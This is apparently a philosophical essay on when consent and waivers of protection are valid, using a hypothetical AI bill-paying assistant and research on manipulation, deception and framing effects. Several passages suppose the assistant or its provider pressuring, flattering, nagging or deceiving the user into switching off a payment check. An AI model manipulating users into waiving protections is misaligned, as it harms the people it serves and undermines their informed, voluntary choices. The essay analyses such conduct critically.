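# Manipulated consent: when an AI system or interface shapes a user's waiver of protection

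## What a waiver does and when it is valid

A person who consents permits others to do what they would otherwise have a duty to her not to do. A waiver is a form of consent in which she gives up a protection that someone else owes her. Patients waive protections when they sign a consent form for an operation, and software users do so when they grant an app access to their files or switch off a warning. Philosophers have studied consent most closely in medicine, and also in sexual ethics, business and politics. AI assistants that handle people's money, messages and files raise the same questions. With these assistants, the party that owes the protection often also words the request to give it up, designs the screen where it appears and decides how often to repeat it.

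Mara uses an assistant that pays her bills. It must ask her before paying any bill above 100 euros. After a week, she switches this check off, and the assistant then pays a 400-euro bill without asking. If switching off the check ended the duty to ask, she cannot complain that nobody asked her, even if the bill turns out to be a mistake. If the duty remained, the assistant failed to do something it still owed her.

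### How consent changes what others owe

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) supplied the vocabulary that most writers on rights still use. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) explains, one person has a claim that another do something if and only if the other has a duty to her to do it. An employee's claim to her wages and her employer's duty to pay them are the same relation, described from each side. Likewise, Mara's claim that the assistant ask before large payments corresponds to the assistant's duty to ask. This is a protective duty, meaning a duty to guard someone against harm or mistake, as is a duty to warn.

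Because the assistant owes this duty to Mara in particular, a breach wrongs her. On the account in *Why does duress undermine consent?* (Dougherty, 2019), she may demand beforehand that the breach not happen, and afterwards she may hold the other party to account and expect an apology and perhaps compensation. A rich person who gives nothing to charity may also act wrongly, but no specific person has that sort of complaint.

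Hohfeld's scheme also includes powers, which are abilities to change claims and duties. People use a power to create a duty when they make a promise, and to release somebody from a duty when they waive a claim. The owner of a computer can waive her claim against a friend by letting him use the machine, or annul the claim altogether by abandoning it. Mara's standing waiver falls between these two, because one act covers every later bill but she can presumably turn the check back on.

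Dougherty's everyday example is a haircut. A hairdresser has a duty not to cut your hair, and your agreement lifts that duty. If you agree only because the hairdresser is threatening you with the scissors, you have still consented in the ordinary sense, but the duty remains. Philosophers call consent valid if it releases the other party from the duty, and invalid otherwise. (Criminal lawyers often use the word "consent" only for valid consent, so what philosophers call invalid consent is, for them, not consent.) Dougherty's account covers both duties to refrain from something, like the hairdresser's, and duties to do something, like the duty of Mara's assistant to ask.

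Surgery is the standard medical case, since an incision made without the patient's valid consent would be battery. Medicine also shows how narrow a release can be. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, consider a patient who agrees when a clinician asks to draw his blood. In that setting, both understand the request to mean a thin needle in the arm and a small amount of blood. A nurse who took two pints could not justify it by the patient's agreement. What Mara released therefore depends on what the request conveyed to her in context, as well as on the literal label beside the switch. If the screen displayed "routine bills", a first invoice for 9,000 euros from an unknown firm may fall outside her waiver, even if the waiver is valid for the electricity bill.

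People disagree about whether an AI system can owe anyone anything. On one view, only a being that can grasp a reason and answer for ignoring it can have duties; others have weaker requirements. The analysis of Mara's waiver applies either way. If the assistant cannot hold the duty to ask, the company that provides it does, much as a bank, not its cash machine, owes customers the right amount of money. The question is then whether Mara's "yes" releases the company from that duty.

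### Competence, understanding and voluntariness

Dougherty argues in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* that people use consent to switch their protection on and off. The standard for valid consent must therefore be high enough that they don't lose protection they need, but low enough that they can permit the haircuts, operations and automatic payments they want. Under the usual standard, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the person must be competent, informed and acting voluntarily. Some bioethicists list five conditions because they count the other party's disclosure and the act of consenting separately.

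Competence is the ability to make the decision in question. It varies with the decision: Dougherty remarks that a person needs a different level of sobriety to get a tattoo than to ride a roller coaster. A person can also lose competence temporarily. In one of his cases, a physician gives an anxious patient a sedative that makes the patient think less clearly and worry less about risk. The patient then agrees to an operation because of the drug, so the consent is invalid. When she touches the switch, Mara must be able to weigh the trouble of confirming bills against the chance of losing money. Most adults can do this easily, so her waiver is unlikely to fail for lack of competence.

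Understanding is more contentious. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018), Millum and Bromwich argue that a person needs to understand only three things: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. In one of their examples, a patient who says yes because she thinks the doctor asked about highway traffic has not consented to a needle. But a person can consent to lend her car for an hour without knowing why the borrower wants it, and a volunteer can consent to take an experimental drug whose risks nobody yet knows. They conclude that consent does not require knowing purposes or risks.

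Dougherty thinks that this asks too little, and he offers a case to show why. A refugee is trapped in a damaged shelter. A medic can pull him out at once, with a 50 per cent risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers who could free him safely, with a 10 per cent risk that the shelter collapses first and kills him. The two share no language, and the medic's gestures convey only the offer to move him. The refugee gives a thumbs-up. He knows what he is agreeing to in the minimal sense, yet it seems wrong to treat his gesture as valid consent, because he doesn't know about the danger or the safer alternative. Dougherty concludes that valid consent requires some grasp of the major risks and the other options.

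The two standards differ sharply in what they require Mara to know. Under the minimal one, she must know that flipping the switch counts as permission and that the assistant will then pay bills of any size without asking. Under Dougherty's, she probably also needs to know that a forged invoice could now go through unseen, and that she could have raised the limit to 300 euros instead of removing it. The choice of standard also matters a great deal in medical research. Millum and Bromwich cite a survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials, in which 29 per cent wrongly believed that the treatment under study had already been proven the best for their cancer and a further 40 per cent were unsure. Nearly two thirds failed to recognise that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard care. A demanding standard would cast doubt on much of the consent on which such trials rest, which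 is uncomfortable but does not by itself show that the standard is wrong.

Even on the minimal view, the party asking for consent must disclose some of what it knows. Millum and Bromwich compare two researchers testing a drug. Both tell the volunteer about risks A and B and add that there may be unknown risks, but the second researcher also knows about risk C and leaves it out. The volunteer understands the same things in both cases, yet the consent is valid only with the first researcher. Withholding risk C must be what invalidates the other consent, because it gives the second researcher illegitimate control over the decision, even if the motive is kind, such as sparing the volunteer worry. They conclude that a person asking for consent must disclose information that she knows, has reason to think is relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear.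 If Mara's provider knows that its assistant sometimes pays the same invoice twice and doesn't tell her, her waiver could be invalid, provided the fact would have changed her mind.

People who choose not to read the terms have a weaker claim that their consent was invalid. Dougherty holds that a person's ignorance of a fact does not always invalidate her consent if the other party disclosed it properly and she decided not to look. If Mara skips three clear sentences above the switch, she is responsible for much of what she missed. She would not be responsible in the same way if she skipped forty screens of legal prose, because Dougherty ties this responsibility to terms of reasonable length.

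A waiver is voluntary only if the decision is Mara's own and not the product of someone's illegitimate control. A threat is the clearest way to fail this condition, but the amount of pressure does not determine whether consent is valid. Dougherty's article on duress compares two cases in which a customer demands entry to a club's VIP area. In the first, he says he will stop coming if he is refused, which would cost the club 1,000 dollars. In the second, he says he will spread false rumours, which would cost it the same. The owner is short of money and gives in both times. Although the pressure is equal, the consent is valid only in the first case, because a customer may take his business elsewhere but may not slander the club. A provider that charges a small fee for each confirmation it sends would seem to resemble the first customer. A provider that agreed to pay Mara's rent on time and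 then threatened to hold it back would resemble the second.

Most of what might push Mara towards the switch is neither a threat nor a lie. Philosophers commonly think that manipulation also undermines valid consent (*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018), but they disagree about what counts as manipulation. Control also comes in degrees, and Millum and Bromwich allow that consent can be valid despite some illegitimate influence. How much is tolerable depends partly on the stakes. In medicine, the requirements for consent tend to rise with the risk of the intervention and with the practitioner's conflicts of interest. By the same reasoning, permission to pay bills of any amount should have to meet stricter requirements than permission to pay bills up to 150 euros.

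### Validity, wrongdoing and permission to proceed

People arguing about consent often treat three questions as one, although the answers can differ: whether the consent is valid, whether anyone did wrong in obtaining it, and whether the other party may act on it.

Someone can act wrongly without invalidating another person's consent. A physician who fails to mention a required fact has breached a duty to the patient. But if the fact would not have changed the patient's decision, Dougherty treats the breach as negligence and the consent as valid. Similarly, if Mara had already decided to drop the check before she saw a misleading screen, the provider would be to blame for the screen, but her waiver could still be valid.

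Consent can also fail, or at least be in doubt, when nobody has behaved badly. In one of Millum and Bromwich's examples, a doctor asks to put a needle into a patient's arm for a muscle biopsy. The consent form describes the needle accurately, and she offers to show him the equipment. He declines, picturing the thin needle of an ordinary blood test. The real one is so much wider that he would have refused it. The doctor had no reason to suspect his mistake and plausibly did nothing wrong, yet it remains an open question whether he consented to the needle she used. So even if manipulation always needs a culprit, an honest provider's waivers may not be valid, because a user can misunderstand an honest screen.

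Whether consent is valid is a separate question from whether it is ethical to proceed. Millum and Bromwich note that a doctor who reasonably but wrongly believes she has valid consent may be ethically permitted to insert a needle. Consent can also be valid when it would be wrong to proceed. They describe Billy, who has epilepsy and is about to join an early trial of a brain implant. The doctor explained everything, but Billy stared out of the window, skimmed the form and asked nothing. He knows that surgeons will open his skull, so his consent may well be valid, but it still seems wrong to enrol him while he probably has no idea of the serious risks. The researchers still owe him a duty of care after he signs. Likewise, an AI assistant with a valid waiver might have reason to stop at a bill that looks fraudulent.

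The separation is harder to make when the pressure comes from a third party. Suppose a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot, and she asks the bystander to do it. Dougherty argues that her request must release the bystander from his duty to leave the teapot alone, because he does not wrong her by complying and would wrong her if he still had that duty. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, likewise assumes that a man who hires a bodyguard because of someone else's threats owes the bodyguard his fee. Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, holds the stricter view that illegitimate threats invalidate a person's consent if they control her decision, whoever makes them. *Consenting Under Coercion* (2023) reports that, on his view, the act may still be permissible. The disagreement is over whether the fact that the bystander may smash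 the teapot shows that the woman released him from his duty. If Millum is right, it does not, and something other than valid consent must explain why he may smash it. The same doubt would arise if a caller posing as Mara's bank frightened her into switching off the check without her provider's knowledge.

### Duties that no waiver can end

Some protections may be impossible to waive. The usual example is the right not to be enslaved, and the right to leave a clinical trial may be another. Will theorists hold that a right gives its holder control over another person's duty, so for them a right that its holder cannot waive is a contradiction. Interest theorists hold that rights serve their holders' interests, and it can be in a person's interest to be unable to waive a right. The examples favour the interest theory on this point, although it has difficulty explaining other rights, such as a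 judge's right to pass sentence, which does not benefit the judge.

Waivers seem easiest to accept when the person can take them back. A patient who asks her doctor to spare her the details until she says otherwise can end the arrangement when she chooses. Mara's check looks similar, since it guards her own money and she can restore it, so it is natural to treat the duty to ask as one she can waive. How someone came to consent affects a waiver's validity only if the duty can be waived, because an unwaivable duty remains even when consent is fully informed and free.

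## How manipulation undermines consent

Mara can release her assistant from the duty to ask, so it matters how she came to do it. Even if nobody threatened her, the assistant may have exaggerated the trouble of confirming bills, made her feel foolish for checking them, or asked her every day until she gave in. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with both rational persuasion and coercion, and these tactics seem to fall between the two. But they disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and about whether and why manipulation invalidates consent.

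### What counts as manipulation

Some philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Claudia Mills and Anne Barnhill hold related views. Shakespeare's Iago fits this account because he gives Othello false beliefs and a jealousy that the facts do not warrant. A provider that stoked Mara's fear of late fees far beyond the real risk would also fit. Nagging is harder to fit, though people commonly count it as manipulation. A teenager who keeps asking for a new phone may leave his parents with no false belief or unsuitable emotion.

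Defenders of the trickery account also disagree about whose standards apply. Mills thinks the manipulator must know that the reasons he offers are bad, while Jason Hanna thinks it is enough that they are bad. If an overconfident provider sincerely assures Mara that forged invoices are no danger, only a view like Hanna's could count the assurance as manipulation.

Other philosophers contrast manipulation with rational persuasion and say that it bypasses a person's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be a perfect case if it worked as people imagine, because an unnoticed message would sell a drink without any deliberation by the buyer. Taken literally, though, this account leaves out guilt trips, flattery and exaggeration, which all give the target something to think about. A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, which is too broad. A graphic picture of what happens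 to people who text while driving is not obviously manipulative, even if it tells the viewer nothing new, and neither is dressing up for a job interview. Massimo Renzo's more recent version avoids both problems by dropping the idea of a bypass. He argues that a manipulator exploits the target's ability to reason and interferes with her efforts to respond to the reasons she has. It remains unclear whether these are the reasons she recognises or those that really apply to her, and whether they include moral reasons as well as prudential ones.

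Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits misdirection, and also framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It does not fit guilt trips or peer pressure, which are hard to miss. Radim Belohrad suggests that the manipulator hides his intentions and not necessarily the influence itself, but teenagers who press a friend to smoke do not hide what they want.

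Some writers see manipulation as pressure too weak to be coercion, typically nagging or peer pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in their 1986 history of informed consent, describe a physician who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. A daily request might put the same kind of pressure on Mara. But Iago manipulates Othello without needing to pressure him, so most of these writers claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

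The accounts can be combined, as Joel Rudinow did in 1978 when he defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The combined definition covers more cases, but it does not explain what deception and pressure have in common. Noggle argues in a 2025 book that both work by inducing a mistake. On his account, the victim of trickery mistakenly adopts a faulty belief or feeling, and the victim of pressure mistakenly acts against her better judgement. The claim about pressure is doubtful as a general rule, because a parent who buys the phone may reasonably decide that peace and quiet is worth the money.

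Shlomo Cohen and Felicia Ackerman think that no set of conditions will capture every case of manipulation. In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out that if manipulative acts share no common feature, no single moral reason can count against all of them. It seems that in that case, no single reason can explain why they undermine consent either. Knowing whether Mara was manipulated may therefore not settle whether her waiver is valid, and it may be more useful to ask how the influence affected her decision.

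### Deception and control over the decision

Manipulation might invalidate consent because the person no longer understands what she is agreeing to, because her decision is no longer voluntary, or because the other party wronged her to get her consent. A lie can involve all three, so it is hard to tell which one invalidates the consent. Dougherty and his critics Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum agree that a lie about a "deal breaker", a fact that would have made the person refuse, invalidates her consent, but they disagree about why.

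Dougherty's explanation, in a 2013 article on deception and sex, starts from the idea that people waive exactly the rights they intend to waive. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, illustrate this with ear piercing. A customer who asks someone to pierce her ears does not permit a dirty needle, even if she never mentions hygiene. On this view, a person has not consented to an event if it has any feature they would object to. In one of Bromwich and Millum's cases, Riya pretends to like Owen's favourite band because he would not otherwise sleep with her. On Dougherty's view, Owen consented only to sex with a fan of the band, so he did not consent to sex with Riya.

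The problem with Dougherty's explanation is that it applies even when nobody has lied. He gives the case of Candace, who asks to store some antique skis in Courtney's basement. Courtney agrees, but neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney's consent is invalid, and he excuses Candace because her ignorance was justified. Bromwich and Millum reply that a person who has good reason to suspect a defect in someone's consent must normally check for it, as a doctor must when a patient seems confused after a head injury. Two people about to sleep together after a first date can be fairly sure that some fact about one of them would deter the other. If Dougherty is right, they should therefore spend at least an hour discussing such possible facts first.

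Bromwich and Millum also argue that Dougherty's view makes consent depend too much on how people feel afterwards. Suppose Owen truthfully tells Riya that he is married. She disapproves of adultery but sleeps with him anyway, and then feels so guilty that she wishes she had refused. She made a choice she regrets, and nobody violated her rights. But she would not have agreed if she had known how bad she would feel, so on Dougherty's view her consent would be invalid. By the same reasoning, if a person found out about a lie and no longer minded, her earlier consent could become valid.

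Their own explanation separates what the person giving consent must understand from what the person receiving it must disclose. A lie about a deal breaker is a failure of disclosure, and it matters because it gives the liar control. Yadira wants 50 dollars from Dashawn. She could threaten to post intimate pictures of him online, or she could falsely tell him that she is collecting for refugee children, knowing that he would give money to them but not to her. Either way, she controls what he does with his money, which she has no right to do. The lie therefore makes his consent involuntary, much as the threat would. Candace knows no more about the skis than Courtney does, so she doesn't control Courtney's decision, and Courtney's consent is valid.

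Both explanations make Mara's waiver invalid if the provider tells her that its assistant has never paid a forged invoice, when it has paid several, and she would not have agreed had she known the truth. They differ if the software has a serious flaw that nobody has discovered. Under Dougherty's view, her waiver would be invalid, although the provider would have an excuse. Under Bromwich and Millum's view, it would be valid, because the provider had no knowledge that it could use to control her. Their view gives providers a clearer standard to meet, but it leaves Mara to bear the consequences of flaws that neither side could have known about.

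Neil Manson thinks that control by deception comes in degrees. He holds that a deceived person's consent is still valid if she would have agreed knowing the truth had her preferences been slightly different. Bromwich and Millum reply that, to control someone, a liar needs only a lie that works on her as she actually is. It is no comfort to her that the truth would not have bothered her if her life had gone a little differently. Their reply seems right about control, although Manson could still say that some lies do less harm than others.

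Wronging someone may not be enough to invalidate her consent. Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Her claim is about wrongness, not validity, but it suggests that a person contesting a waiver should name the right that the other party infringed. Mara could do this easily if the provider lied to her, but it would be much harder if the provider merely flattered her. Sarah Buss, who doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy, observes that a manipulator usually relies on his target to make her own choice.

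### Dr Khan's white coat

*Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* (Mandava and Millum, 2013) gives a hypothetical test case that relies on respect for doctors and involves no lie. Dr Khan is struggling to recruit patients for a trial of a blood pressure drug, and a colleague suggests that he use the "white coat effect". A nurse should show the patients into his office and leave them waiting, as if it were a privilege to see him. He should then sit behind his desk in his coat and stethoscope and ask them to enroll. The colleague says they will agree because people don't like to refuse doctors.

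Mandava and Millum use "manipulation" only for non-coercive influence that disrespects a person's autonomy. They divide it into three kinds and believe that only deception about the decision itself invalidates consent.

| Influence | Example | Is the consent valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive manipulation: lying about facts that bear on the decision | Bill sells Anne a broken bike for 100 dollars after telling her it is in perfect condition | No |
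| Motivational manipulation: making someone act on a desire that she would reject on reflection | A Hare Krishna member gives a passer-by a flower, then asks for a donation, and she feels bad about walking on | Yes |
| Circumstantial manipulation: wrongfully changing someone's options so that agreeing becomes the reasonable choice | Peter invites John to dinner and leaves his wallet at home on purpose, so John pays | Yes |
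| Coercion (not a form of manipulation) | A robber demands Rebecca's money at gunpoint | No |

They reach these verdicts by asking what makes coerced consent invalid. A threat to shoot someone invalidates her consent, but a threat to splash her shoes does not. They think a threat invalidates consent when people would stop holding her responsible for what she did, which is roughly when she has no reasonable alternative. The passer-by with the flower has a reasonable alternative, since she can keep her money and walk away. She also knows what she is giving and to whom. She may regret her donation, but she cannot claim it back as if the man had stolen it.

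Dr Khan's plan is motivational manipulation because it would make patients act on a wish to please an important person, which most of them would not consider a good reason to join a drug trial. They would still know what the trial involved and could refuse, so on this account their consent would be valid. Mandava and Millum nonetheless judge the plan unethical, because manipulation always counts against an action and only a sufficiently valuable result that nobody could achieve by a less objectionable method can justify it. A trial of another blood pressure drug hardly meets that standard. Mandava and Millum are more lenient about research in a district of northern Ghana, where researchers cannot work without going through the local chief, even though his approval may put pressure on people to take part.

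Not everyone accepts that recruiters may ever use manipulation. Merz (2023), in *A response to Al et al. Trials 2023;24:233*, rejects another defence of manipulative recruitment as "an affront to voluntariness". The test that Mandava and Millum use is also open to question. Faden and Beauchamp thought that some manipulation controls a person enough to invalidate her consent, but they gave no criteria for identifying it. Mandava and Millum borrow a criterion from coercion, which works by making a person's options worse. Nagging and flattery affect how well a person chooses among her options without changing them. If Mara gives in on the thirtieth day because she is worn out, her waiver still passes the test because she could have said no, however little judgement she used.

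Dr Khan could also appeal to his patients' trust without manipulating them, provided the trust was warranted. Mandava and Millum discuss a research centre in Ghana whose earlier work had improved health in the district, so residents assumed its new projects were good for them too. A researcher who mentions the centre when recruiting for a project like its earlier ones gives residents a sound reason to join, but he exploits their trust if he uses its name to recruit for a study that only helps his own career. Similarly, an assistant that has handled a week of small bills correctly may fairly remind Mara of that record. But the record is weak evidence of how the assistant would handle a forged invoice for 9,000 euros, and a provider that presented it as strong evidence would be misusing her trust.

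### Preferences with a troubling history

These arguments concern what happens around the time of the request. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, considers what happens earlier. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), he argues that consent can be less than fully effective even if it rests on a person's genuine preferences and the other party has not threatened or deceived her.

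Pettigrew imagines that a friend admires an ornament on your shelf and you offer it as a gift. You always want others to have what they want, because your family punished you whenever you sought something for yourself. The preference is your own, and you endorse it when you think about it. Pettigrew still finds it wrong for the friend to take the ornament, though less wrong than taking it without an offer. In another case, a patient agrees to an experimental operation that might cure him or kill him. Without it he will be unable to work, and everything he has read, watched and learned at school has taught him that only productive lives have value. Pettigrew thinks the patient's consent, too, may not be completely effective.

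Outside influence alone does not weaken consent, because nearly all preferences have outside influences. Even unjust influence does not always weaken it. For example, Holt never wanted children, but gives in to pressure from a partner and from a society that penalises childless people. Raising the child then changes Holt's mind, and games that once seemed dull come to look like a way of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew regards that consent as fully effective, although the new preference would not exist without the earlier injustice.

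Pettigrew attributes the difference to how each preference formed. Holt's came from long attention to the thing itself, which left Holt room to judge it. The threat of punishment left the ornament's owner little room to decide whether to be so self-denying. The patient had room to decide but lacked the resources to do so, because his society gave him strong evidence for one view of a valuable life and no access to others.

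The argument rests mainly on intuitions about a few cases, which may be hard to tell apart in practice. Pettigrew notes that people sometimes come to prefer an option because they have already chosen it and want to justify the choice. Holt's new enthusiasm might have arisen this way, and Holt might not be able to tell. The idea of partly effective consent also fits awkwardly with the usual view that a duty either remains or does not. Perhaps the friend who takes the ornament still breaches a duty, but a weaker one.

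Pettigrew confines his claim to unjust social pressure, so it does not apply directly to a week with a payment assistant, but his contrast is still useful there. Mara might have come to dislike the check because she read each request and found every bill in order, or because the assistant reported every minute she could save and never mentioned the wrong bills the check had caught. Her preference would be equally sincere in both cases, but only in the first would she have formed it by looking at what the check does.

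### What ordinary people count as consent

Nearly all philosophers think that a lie about a deal breaker invalidates consent, but most Americans in a series of surveys did not. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers gave online participants short stories in which one person knowingly lies about something that the other has called decisive. In one, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, Frank falsely says he is unmarried, and she agrees to sleep with him. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated Ellen's consent at 77 on average, and only 12 per cent chose a number below 50. They still rated Frank's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness.

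The pattern also appeared in cases that didn't involve sex. The average was 67 for a patient whose doctor lied that his insurance would cover ankle surgery, 73 for house buyers whose seller lied about termites, and 82 for a man who let in police officers after they lied about what they were looking for. It was lower, about 49, when a man lied about having HIV and infected his partner. A nationally representative sample gave similar answers to five of the stories.

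Sommers asked participants about punishment to test whether they were using "consent" loosely, to mean only that the person said yes. They thought that someone who tricked another person into agreeing to sex or surgery deserved less punishment than someone who went ahead with no agreement, so they did attach moral weight to the "yes". They were also less willing to find consent when the other party had used threats or intoxicants. It seems to matter to them whether the lie concerns the nature of the act or something incidental to it. Courts have also drawn this distinction, but many scholars reject it. In a follow-up, *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023), Sommers looked for a way to measure what people treat as essential to an act without asking them about consent. A linguistic test built on the word "by" predicted their judgements of consent, but one built on the phrase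 "basically doing" did not.

People also don't require careful thought for consent to be valid. *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2022) described a man who agrees to ankle surgery. In one version he thinks the decision through, in another he is able to but doesn't, and in a third he is incapable of doing so. Other stories involved sex and police entering a home. On a seven-point scale, the 364 participants rated the validity of the consent at 5.98 when the person thought carefully, 6.38 when he could have but did not, and 4.78 when he was incapable. They did recognise that the careless decision was less likely to be the right one.

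In a second study, with 384 participants, Marvin had a specific failing: acting on impulse, giving in to peer pressure, ignoring available information or following a superstition. The ratings were 6.15 when he overcame the failing, 5.93 when he could have but did not, and 5.21 when he was unable to. Surgery was the right choice for him in the first version and the wrong choice in the other two. The small gap between the first two ratings was not statistically significant, though the evidence that there is no difference at all was weak. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers set aside interference by other people, so their results do not show what participants would say if someone had deliberately exploited Marvin's impulses.

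Lay opinion about pressure, then, seems closer to Mandava and Millum than to those who require a well-made decision, but lay opinion about deception contradicts almost everyone. These surveys do not show which view is correct. Sommers herself holds that they reveal what people think, not what is right or what the law should be. Jongepier and Klenk doubt that surveys can settle what manipulation is, particularly if understanding the concept takes some expertise. Lay judgements about deception also change with information. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers found that telling people about laws against deceiving consumers changed their legal and moral views of fraudulently induced contracts, although many still felt that the written terms were final.

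The surveys are better evidence of how people will behave after being deceived. Sommers warns that victims may not complain, because they believe they gave up their rights by agreeing. If Mara learned that her provider had lied about forged invoices, she might well be angry and still assume that the 400-euro payment was her responsibility.

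## When the wording of a request changes the answer

A provider can also change Mara's answer without lying to her or wearing her down, by describing the same choice in different but equivalent words. The resulting change in her answer is called a framing effect. In the usual example, patients are more likely to agree to an operation when a surgeon tells them that 90 per cent of people survive it than when the surgeon says that 10 per cent die.

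The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea of framing effects in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). These effects conflict with a principle they call invariance, which says that a preference between two options should not depend on how the options are described. They point out in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that invariance is so basic to theories of rational choice that theorists usually assume it without stating it.

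### The lung cancer experiment

Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, ran the classic medical experiment. They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some participants read how many people out of 100 live after each treatment, and others read how many die.

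| Wording | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 90 live through treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five years | All live through treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five years |
| Mortality | 10 die during or soon after surgery, 32 die by the end of one year and 66 by the end of five years | None die during treatment, 23 die by the end of one year and 78 by the end of five years |

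Surgery kills some patients at once, but more patients are alive five years after surgery than after radiation. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that, overall, 75 per cent of participants chose surgery when they read about survival and 58 per cent when they read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman report a wider gap for the wordings in the table. The share of people choosing radiation rose from 18 per cent with the survival wording to 44 per cent with the mortality wording. Physicians and statistically trained business students were at least as susceptible as patients. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting immediate deaths from 10 to 0 seems a bigger improvement than raising the number of survivors from 90 to 100.

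Some of the effect may come from misreading the numbers. When Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan, 81.3 per cent chose surgery with the survival wording and only 20 per cent with the mortality wording. But several students who read the mortality version complained that the figures were wrong. They had added 10, 32 and 66 to get 108 deaths among 100 patients, not realising that each figure included the earlier ones. Macchi and Zulato then gave other students a version in which 10 patients die during surgery, 22 more by the end of the first year and 34 more by the end of the fifth. The gap almost disappeared, with 73.3 per cent choosing surgery in the survival version and 71.1 per cent in the mortality version.

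People may also read "10 die" as "at least 10 die", which makes the operation sound more dangerous than it is. Yeo, in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, draws on Mandel's experiments about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Of 147 participants, 64 per cent said they had read figures like "400 die" as a minimum, and 30 per cent as exact. In another experiment, the framing effect disappeared when Mandel added the word "exactly". Some later studies failed to replicate this result, and participants may have reported whichever reading made their earlier choice look sensible. Yeo thinks a reasonable suspicion that patients misread the figures is still enough to require doctors to add the word, since doing so takes almost no effort.

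The effect is also less dependable outside the laboratory. Siminoff and Fetting, in *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, studied how 100 patients and their physicians decided on further treatment for breast cancer. They found no significant link between how the outcomes were framed and the treatment chosen, though a study of that size could miss a modest effect. *Reference-Point Theory* notes that even in experiments, the size of the effect depends on the format and on whether people have to give reasons for their choice. A framing effect in a large group therefore does not show that Mara would have answered differently.

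### Which answer counts

A patient's consent is doubtful if she misunderstands the risk of surgery. The case is harder when she has the facts right but her answer depends on how the surgeon states them. She agrees when he says that 90 per cent of patients survive, but would have refused if he had said that 10 per cent die. Both descriptions are true and equally informative. If both answers reflect her wishes equally well, it is unclear why the one she happened to give should release the surgeon from his duty not to operate.

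Jason Hanna argued in 2011 that it does not release him. According to Director's *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* (2024), Hanna's argument is that both descriptions cover what matters morally about the operation, so the patient seems both to have waived her right, because she agreed under one description, and to have kept it, because she would refuse under the other. Hanna does not think her actual answer can settle the matter, since it is hard to believe that permission to operate depends on "something as trivial as how the question is asked". He also does not think it helps to ask what she would have said if wording did not affect her. Chwang agrees in *Consent's Been Framed*, partly because nobody can reliably find out.

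Hanna concludes that such a patient's consent is irrelevant to whether the surgeon may proceed, and he suggests that philosophers may have to reconsider whether consent waives rights at all. If her consent doesn't count because she might have refused under different wording, the unwelcome consequence seems to be that her refusal doesn't count either when she might have consented. Someone else would then have to decide what is good for her, and Hanna does favour using framing to steer patients towards the medically better option.

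In *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, Luke Gelinas (2015) argues that a tendency to reverse one's choice does not by itself invalidate consent. He quotes Hanna's own principle that consent is insufficiently informed if the person would refuse under a more informative description. If the surgeon fails to mention a risk of paralysis that would have made the patient refuse, her readiness to refuse matters because it shows that she lacked information. But "10 per cent die" is no more informative than "90 per cent survive", so her readiness to refuse on hearing it does not show that she lacked information. Hanna objects that this considers only the quantity of information and ignores other influences on a choice. Other influences, such as threats, can certainly invalidate consent, but Hanna still has to show that wording can too.

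Gelinas also allows that people may understand one description less well than the other. If negative descriptions regularly caused misunderstanding, and the surgeon knew this, the mortality description might not be adequate on its own. The Milan students' results suggest that this can happen.

Director goes further than Gelinas and argues that framing does not, in general, undermine consent. People often agree to things for trivial reasons, such as a good mood or a new partner's cologne, and their consent is still valid. A furniture seller who says that 90 per cent of his couches last more than five years need not add that 10 per cent do not. Director also imagines a waiter who refuses to serve the salad a customer ordered, on the grounds that she would have ordered the steak if he had mentioned it. The refusal would be absurd, but the example fits framing poorly because the customer did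 not know about the steak. The couch example fits better because the buyer has all the information under either wording.

Hanna might reply that consent is invalid when it depends on something that should not matter to the person's decision. Director objects that this would be paternalistic, because it would let others override competent adults merely for being irrational. He also holds that framing cannot deceive anyone, because the two descriptions are equivalent by definition. Yeo answers that a listener can still draw a false conclusion from what the doctor says. Yeo seems right here, because Director's defence covers only patients who understand both descriptions equally well, and a doctor cannot assume that every patient does.

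### Framing compared with ignorance

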